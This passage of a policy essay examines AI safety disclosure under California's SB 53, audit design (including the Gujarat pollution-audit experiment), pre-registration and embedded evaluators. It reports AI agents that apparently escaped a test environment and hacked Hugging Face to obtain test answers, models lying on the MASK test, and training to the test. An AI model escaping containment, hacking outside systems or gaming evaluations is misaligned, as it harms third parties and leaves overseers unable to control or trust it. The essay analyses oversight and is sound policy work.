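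The Google dispute is about whether a release needed its own report. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer about hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Some of the gap probably comes from the extra reasoning time rather than the update, but the increase still looks material.

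A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people could use a leading model for a week while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluations.

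If Gallagher is right, SB 53 probably required a transparency report on February 12. But Google could argue that it had not substantially modified the model if Deep Think was only Gemini 3 Pro with more time to reason. The stronger claim that Google released a leading model without any safety evaluation is unproven, because Google says it ran additional tests. Google had apparently published no results from those tests when the update came out, so outsiders couldn't check this.

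An earlier dispute over xAI falls outside SB 53 because the releases came before the law took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That result may be just below the limit by coincidence, but a reader would want to know how many times xAI had run the test.

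### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. At an August hearing, OES official Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena explain why OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires a model to use deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They thought it was uncertain whether the incident met each part of this definition, and that the requirement of higher risk was the hardest to satisfy. One of the two models was also unreleased, so OpenAI didn't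 yet have to publish a transparency report on it.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that less than a month later, before Astra's release, OpenAI also disclosed the model's Critical rating and said it had paused some internal work on the model. These are points in OpenAI's favour, but because the disclosures were voluntary, the company could decide what to disclose and when.

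OpenAI allowed the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators stated these limits in their report. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose similar limits on outside assessments before a release, but the final law requires them to disclose only the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

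### Enforcement and proposals by December 2026

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's office responded to similar criticism by saying the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena can obtain records that developers leave out of their summaries. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate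 safeguards. The allegation concerns OpenAI's control of its models rather than its summaries of tests. California does not appear to have penalised any developer over a summary so far.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't change what a developer has to put in a summary of its test results.

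*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, defends SB 53 as a critical first step. It argues that California should let companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that the state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The report's writers and advisers include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and OES. SB 53 currently does much more to support trust in companies' claims than to verify them, because OES receives summaries and has no audit to compare them with.

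Developers may hire outside auditors before the law requires them to. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary. In October, companies and evaluators were still negotiating who would control what evaluators published.

California lawmakers have since proposed that independent safety auditors also work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). These auditors could see test results before the developer decided which ones to summarise.

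## Rules that limit what a firm can choose

An auditor who works inside an AI company may see a bad test result that the company leaves out of its summary, but the public will learn of it only if the rules let the auditor publish it. Lawmakers can also limit the company's choices by specifying what a summary must contain and how long it must stay online, making the company commit to its tests before it sees the results, or changing who picks and pays the auditor.

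### Fixed contents and permanent archives

If a law prescribes the contents of a summary, the firm can no longer choose which questions to answer. Regulation G does this for adjusted earnings, and the EU's template does it for training data. The STREAM checklist covers dangerous-capability tests, but it is voluntary. So far, the EU's template seems to have helped mainly by exposing omissions, such as the names of crawled websites.

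Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws, based on their difficulties with New York's hiring audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for the audits and extracting their figures, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry estimate that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, although the law would not cover all such software.

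They propose a central archive. Employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all on one web page. Each employer would also post its audit at a standard address that includes the year, and would have to keep the old ones online. Employers could then no longer overwrite last year's audit or quietly take down a bad one. The best evidence for such an archive comes from fields with existing archives. Old prospectuses showed how mutual funds switched indexes, and the FDA's collection let researchers compare almost 30 years of device summaries.

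The format also matters. New York's audits came as reports, slide presentations and web pages, and the researchers sometimes had to copy tables by hand. They want a machine-readable file with the tool's version number, the date it was first used and the period the data covers. A computer could then find identical results in different employers' reports, or check whether a better ratio came with a new version of the tool. Evaluation Cards already does something similar for published model scores.

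Other recommendations would limit which figures a firm can choose. Auditors would report disparities across the whole range of scores. The public would then see both impact ratios for the tool in the earlier example, 0.92 at the median and 0.54 in the top tenth. Auditors would also report how the tool treated applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

This last addition can reduce uncertainty a good deal. Suppose again that a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, with another 100 applicants unidentified. By the researchers' method, group B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Now suppose the audit adds that the tool selected 45 of the 100. In the worst case, group B includes only the 55 rejected applicants, so its rate is 90/255 and its ratio is 0.71. In the best case, it includes only the 45 selected applicants and its ratio is 1.10, so the range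 is about two fifths narrower than before.

Uploading an existing audit would cost an employer little. The legal risk could cost more, because a permanent public file is easier for an applicant's lawyer to find. That risk gives an employer with poor ratios another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register a compliant audit with the agency before using a tool. An employer that considers itself exempt would register nothing, so an archive doesn't solve the problem of null compliance. Requiring employers to file a short explanation when they claim an exemption might help more, though it would create paperwork for many firms that really are exempt. The researchers don't expect their recommendations to be enough to make audits effective.

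### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

Registration, often called pre-registration, means recording in advance what question a test is meant to answer, how the testers will measure the result and what would count as success. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits of frontier developers, so that auditors don't come up with reasons for a conclusion after seeing the data.

Requiring a developer to name one test beforehand and publish its result takes away the choice of which result to publish. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each of ten independent tests has a 20% chance of giving a reassuringly low score by luck. A developer that may run all ten and publish any one has an 89% chance of finding a low score (1 − 0.8^10). Under the requirement, its chance is 20%.

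If the sponsor of a drug trial registers survival as the main outcome and then publishes an article about pain relief, readers can discover the switch by comparing the article with the register. If the sponsor publishes nothing, the register still shows that the trial took place. Registration didn't make sponsors report on time, but it let researchers find that most of the trials with a legal duty to report had missed the deadline.

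An AI developer could also try out tests before registering one. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial on hundreds of patients before it registers the real one, but a developer can test a model privately in an afternoon. It could run ten tests and register the one with the lowest score. If that score was luck, running the test again after registration will probably expose it. If the test is too easy to fail, the model will score low again. Registration therefore works well against lucky runs but poorly against badly chosen tests. To prevent those, someone other than the developer has to choose the tests, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

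Registering thresholds might be even more useful. If Anthropic had registered in advance that an estimate of, say, 30 days of saved work would count as dangerous, readers of its Mythos 5.2 system card would know what result could have changed its decision. But thresholds are still partly guesswork, so some will turn out to be foolish. A sensible rule would let a developer depart from a threshold if it published the original threshold, the result and its reasons. Developers would still have an incentive to set thresholds too high.

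Registration can also make an audit too rigid. Some of the most important findings are ones nobody planned to look for, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope when something unexpected turns up. A registered audit can allow this if the report gives every registered result and labels the rest as later additions. The case for registering AI tests still depends mostly on the acceptance of registration in other sciences, and Brundage and colleagues don't cite a trial of it on AI audits.

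### The audit experiment in Gujarat

There is much better evidence on who should pick and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution.

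Under the scheme's rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

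- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

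Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants in the old system, without the auditors' knowledge. The results were especially clear for particulates, a form of air pollution. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
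| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row compares the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit with the share that the engineers found. The auditors' share was higher, and the reform cut the difference by about 80%. This result held when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so the reform didn't work only by attracting more honest people.

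A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants in the reformed system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

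The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got every part. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. They find some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately, but it comes from a comparison they did not randomise.

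Gujarat made much of the reform permanent. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring auditors to be assigned at random. Its *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee.

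### What would differ for AI audits

Studies in other industries also suggest that auditors are lenient with the clients who choose them. Raji and colleagues cite research in which car owners with a choice of inspectors picked the lenient ones. In another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them.

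Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues make the same point and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

New York's hiring audits would be a fairly good place to try the Gujarat system. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, so a city agency could assign them at random. But the auditors in Gujarat had made up readings, whereas the main worry in New York is that an auditor correctly analyses records that the client has chosen. A second auditor who checked the arithmetic on the same records would find no error. The city would therefore also have to specify which records the auditor receives, for instance those of everyone who applied in the past 12 months.

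Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier developers. There are few of these developers and few people qualified to audit them, so the choice might be between only two or three audit firms that all hope for more work from the same clients. The auditor chosen would also often not know the company's systems. Raji and colleagues describe mixed evidence on requiring auditors to rotate between clients, because an auditor who stays longer learns more about the client but may also become more sympathetic to it.

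Repeat measurements would also be less decisive for AI evaluations than for chimney emissions. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A low score might therefore come from leniency or from lack of skill. Paying evaluators by accuracy would require an agreed correct score, which usually doesn't exist. Paying them for finding problems that others can reproduce might be more practical.

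Accurate audits may also change less in New York than in Gujarat, where polluting plants could lose their electricity. A New York employer can publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool. Better audits would inform applicants and lawyers, and perhaps embarrass some employers, but they might not have the effect they had in Gujarat unless a regulator acted on the results.

Independent audits also cost more. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of the repeat visits. A frontier AI audit costs far more, so the money would have to come from a levy on developers or from public funds.

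### How thorough the audit was

A firm can also mislead readers by calling an audit "independent" and letting them assume it was more thorough than it was. Brundage and colleagues propose that every auditor state one of four assurance levels. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely takes the company's word for the rest | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that need skilled elicitation | $300,000–600,000 |
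| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas not sampled, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Has access to all systems and decisions for several years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Monitors systems and hardware continuously, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

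Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picked results among the problems a level 2 audit can detect, but not among those a level 1 audit can. A level 1 auditor could truthfully report finding no sign of danger without knowing that the company had discarded a worse result. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

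The auditor's statement of scope also limits a company's choice of what to let the auditor examine. A company may have dozens of versions of a model in use, including some with fewer restrictions for its own staff. If the auditor sees only the best-behaved version, the findings can all be correct and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An expert would then apply the scepticism that the theory of unraveling expects of ordinary readers.

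Audit Cards, the template that Staufer and colleagues propose, covers much of the same information in a shorter form. It includes who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the auditor also gives reasons, assumptions and limitations. A developer can add this information to an existing system card.

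The researchers scored each of the 20 evaluation reports from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Even the few reports that scored above 0 on this last item mostly described contracts with people who had provided human baseline scores. Google's four documents averaged from 0.56 to 1.44 across all items, so the same company could disclose much more in one report than in another.

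These scores measure only disclosure, so a report that admitted to having no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. The template therefore removes the option of keeping quiet about a weakness, but it doesn't make anyone fix it. Filling it in also takes time that small evaluators may not have, and readers can't verify the answers.

### Who decides what outside assessors publish

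The public learns little from even a thorough audit if the company controls the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements in which evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its staff. In the first, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, in less than 24 hours.

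The developer and the evaluators can agree to publish nothing, to disclose only that the assessment took place, to publish a summary of the findings, or to publish a detailed report with the evidence. They can also agree on an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, though the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment.

An exit clause lets developers hide some bad news, but it is considerably better than complete secrecy if readers notice when findings are missing. Suppose that one developer in five has serious faults, that evaluators always find them, and that developers block every bad report along with a tenth of the good ones, to protect trade secrets. Of the blocked reports, 71% are bad (0.20/0.28), so a reader who knows that an assessment took place but sees no findings should be worried. Now suppose that half of all developers never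 have an assessment and that nobody announces the others. The chance that a silent developer has serious faults is then only 31%, because most silent developers have nothing to publish. Doubt about whether a firm has anything to publish protects silent firms in Dye's model, and announcing the assessment removes much of that doubt.

Real readers may draw the opposite conclusion. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely stating that an assessment took place could create a false sense of security, since people may take a developer's participation as a sign that all is well. The laboratory experiments on silence, in which many people were not suspicious enough, suggest this is a serious risk. Requiring a sentence such as "the developer blocked publication of the findings" would probably help.

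Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would have the final say. They would also state whether any cuts affected their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed similar limits. A developer could redact commercial secrets or security details, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

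Practice has been less strict. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's offices, their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR and Redwood discussed the significance of the redactions in their report. For a broader METR report on frontier risks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information and let METR publish without their approval, but METR noted that it had removed some context without marking each cut.

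The developer may also choose when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers might commission one-off assessments mainly when they expect good findings. Keeping evaluators at the developer's offices permanently would remove that choice and let them check whether the developer had fixed earlier problems. It would also take up scarce staff and might make the evaluators too close to the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should review the findings from time to time.

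### Objections to stricter rules

Developers can reasonably object that published detail might help someone misuse a model. A list of the questions about making a virus that a model answered well could be dangerous, and so could an account of how to evade a company's monitoring. But most of the information that these rules require is harmless. The number of runs, the threshold, the auditor's fee and the fact that three of eight tests gave worrying results wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Evaluators can leave the dangerous details out of the public version, mark where they did so, and give the full report to the company's board or a regulator. Marking a gap also reveals something, and some companies will argue that even this is too much, but without the marks readers can't tell that anything is missing.

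Another objection is that fixed measures encourage developers to train their models for the test. If a law names a set of questions, a developer can teach its model the answers, or to refuse those questions and little else. Inspections in other fields have the same problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

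A law can reduce the problem by fixing the measure and keeping the questions secret. New York's law works a little like this, since it fixes the impact ratio as the measure and the applicants change every year. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on the auditors' questions. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions so they could later check whether a model had trained on them. Ideally, they would run the tests on a system that the company can't observe. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

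Tests also go out of date. A benchmark that separated safe models from dangerous ones in 2025 may be uninformative once every new model gets nearly full marks, and laws are slow to change. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against registration or archives, which work with any test. An agency could let developers retire a test if they published their last result on it beside their first result on its replacement.

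An audit's conclusions can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to them, such as the model version and its safeguards, and withdrawing or downgrading the conclusions when those conditions change. Deciding which changes count is hard, because a developer may adjust its safeguards every week and there is no agreed measure of how large a change should trigger a new review.

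Finally, a candid firm may suffer more than a silent one. The Norwegian researchers could criticise Anthropic for playing down worse safety results because Anthropic had published those results. If it had written only three sentences, they would have had much less to criticise. Similarly, an employer that posts a poor impact ratio may attract a lawsuit that a silent competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues report that developers may also hesitate to host evaluators because an assessment could uncover improprieties that bring legal trouble or bad publicity.

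This worry is plausible, though it rests more on the fears of firms and their lawyers than on measured losses. It supports applying the same disclosure rules to every firm and enforcing them, because disclosure hurts a firm most when its competitors can stay silent. Lawmakers could also restrict the use of published audits as evidence in court. More employers might then publish their audits, but rejected applicants would lose one of the main ways those audits could help them.
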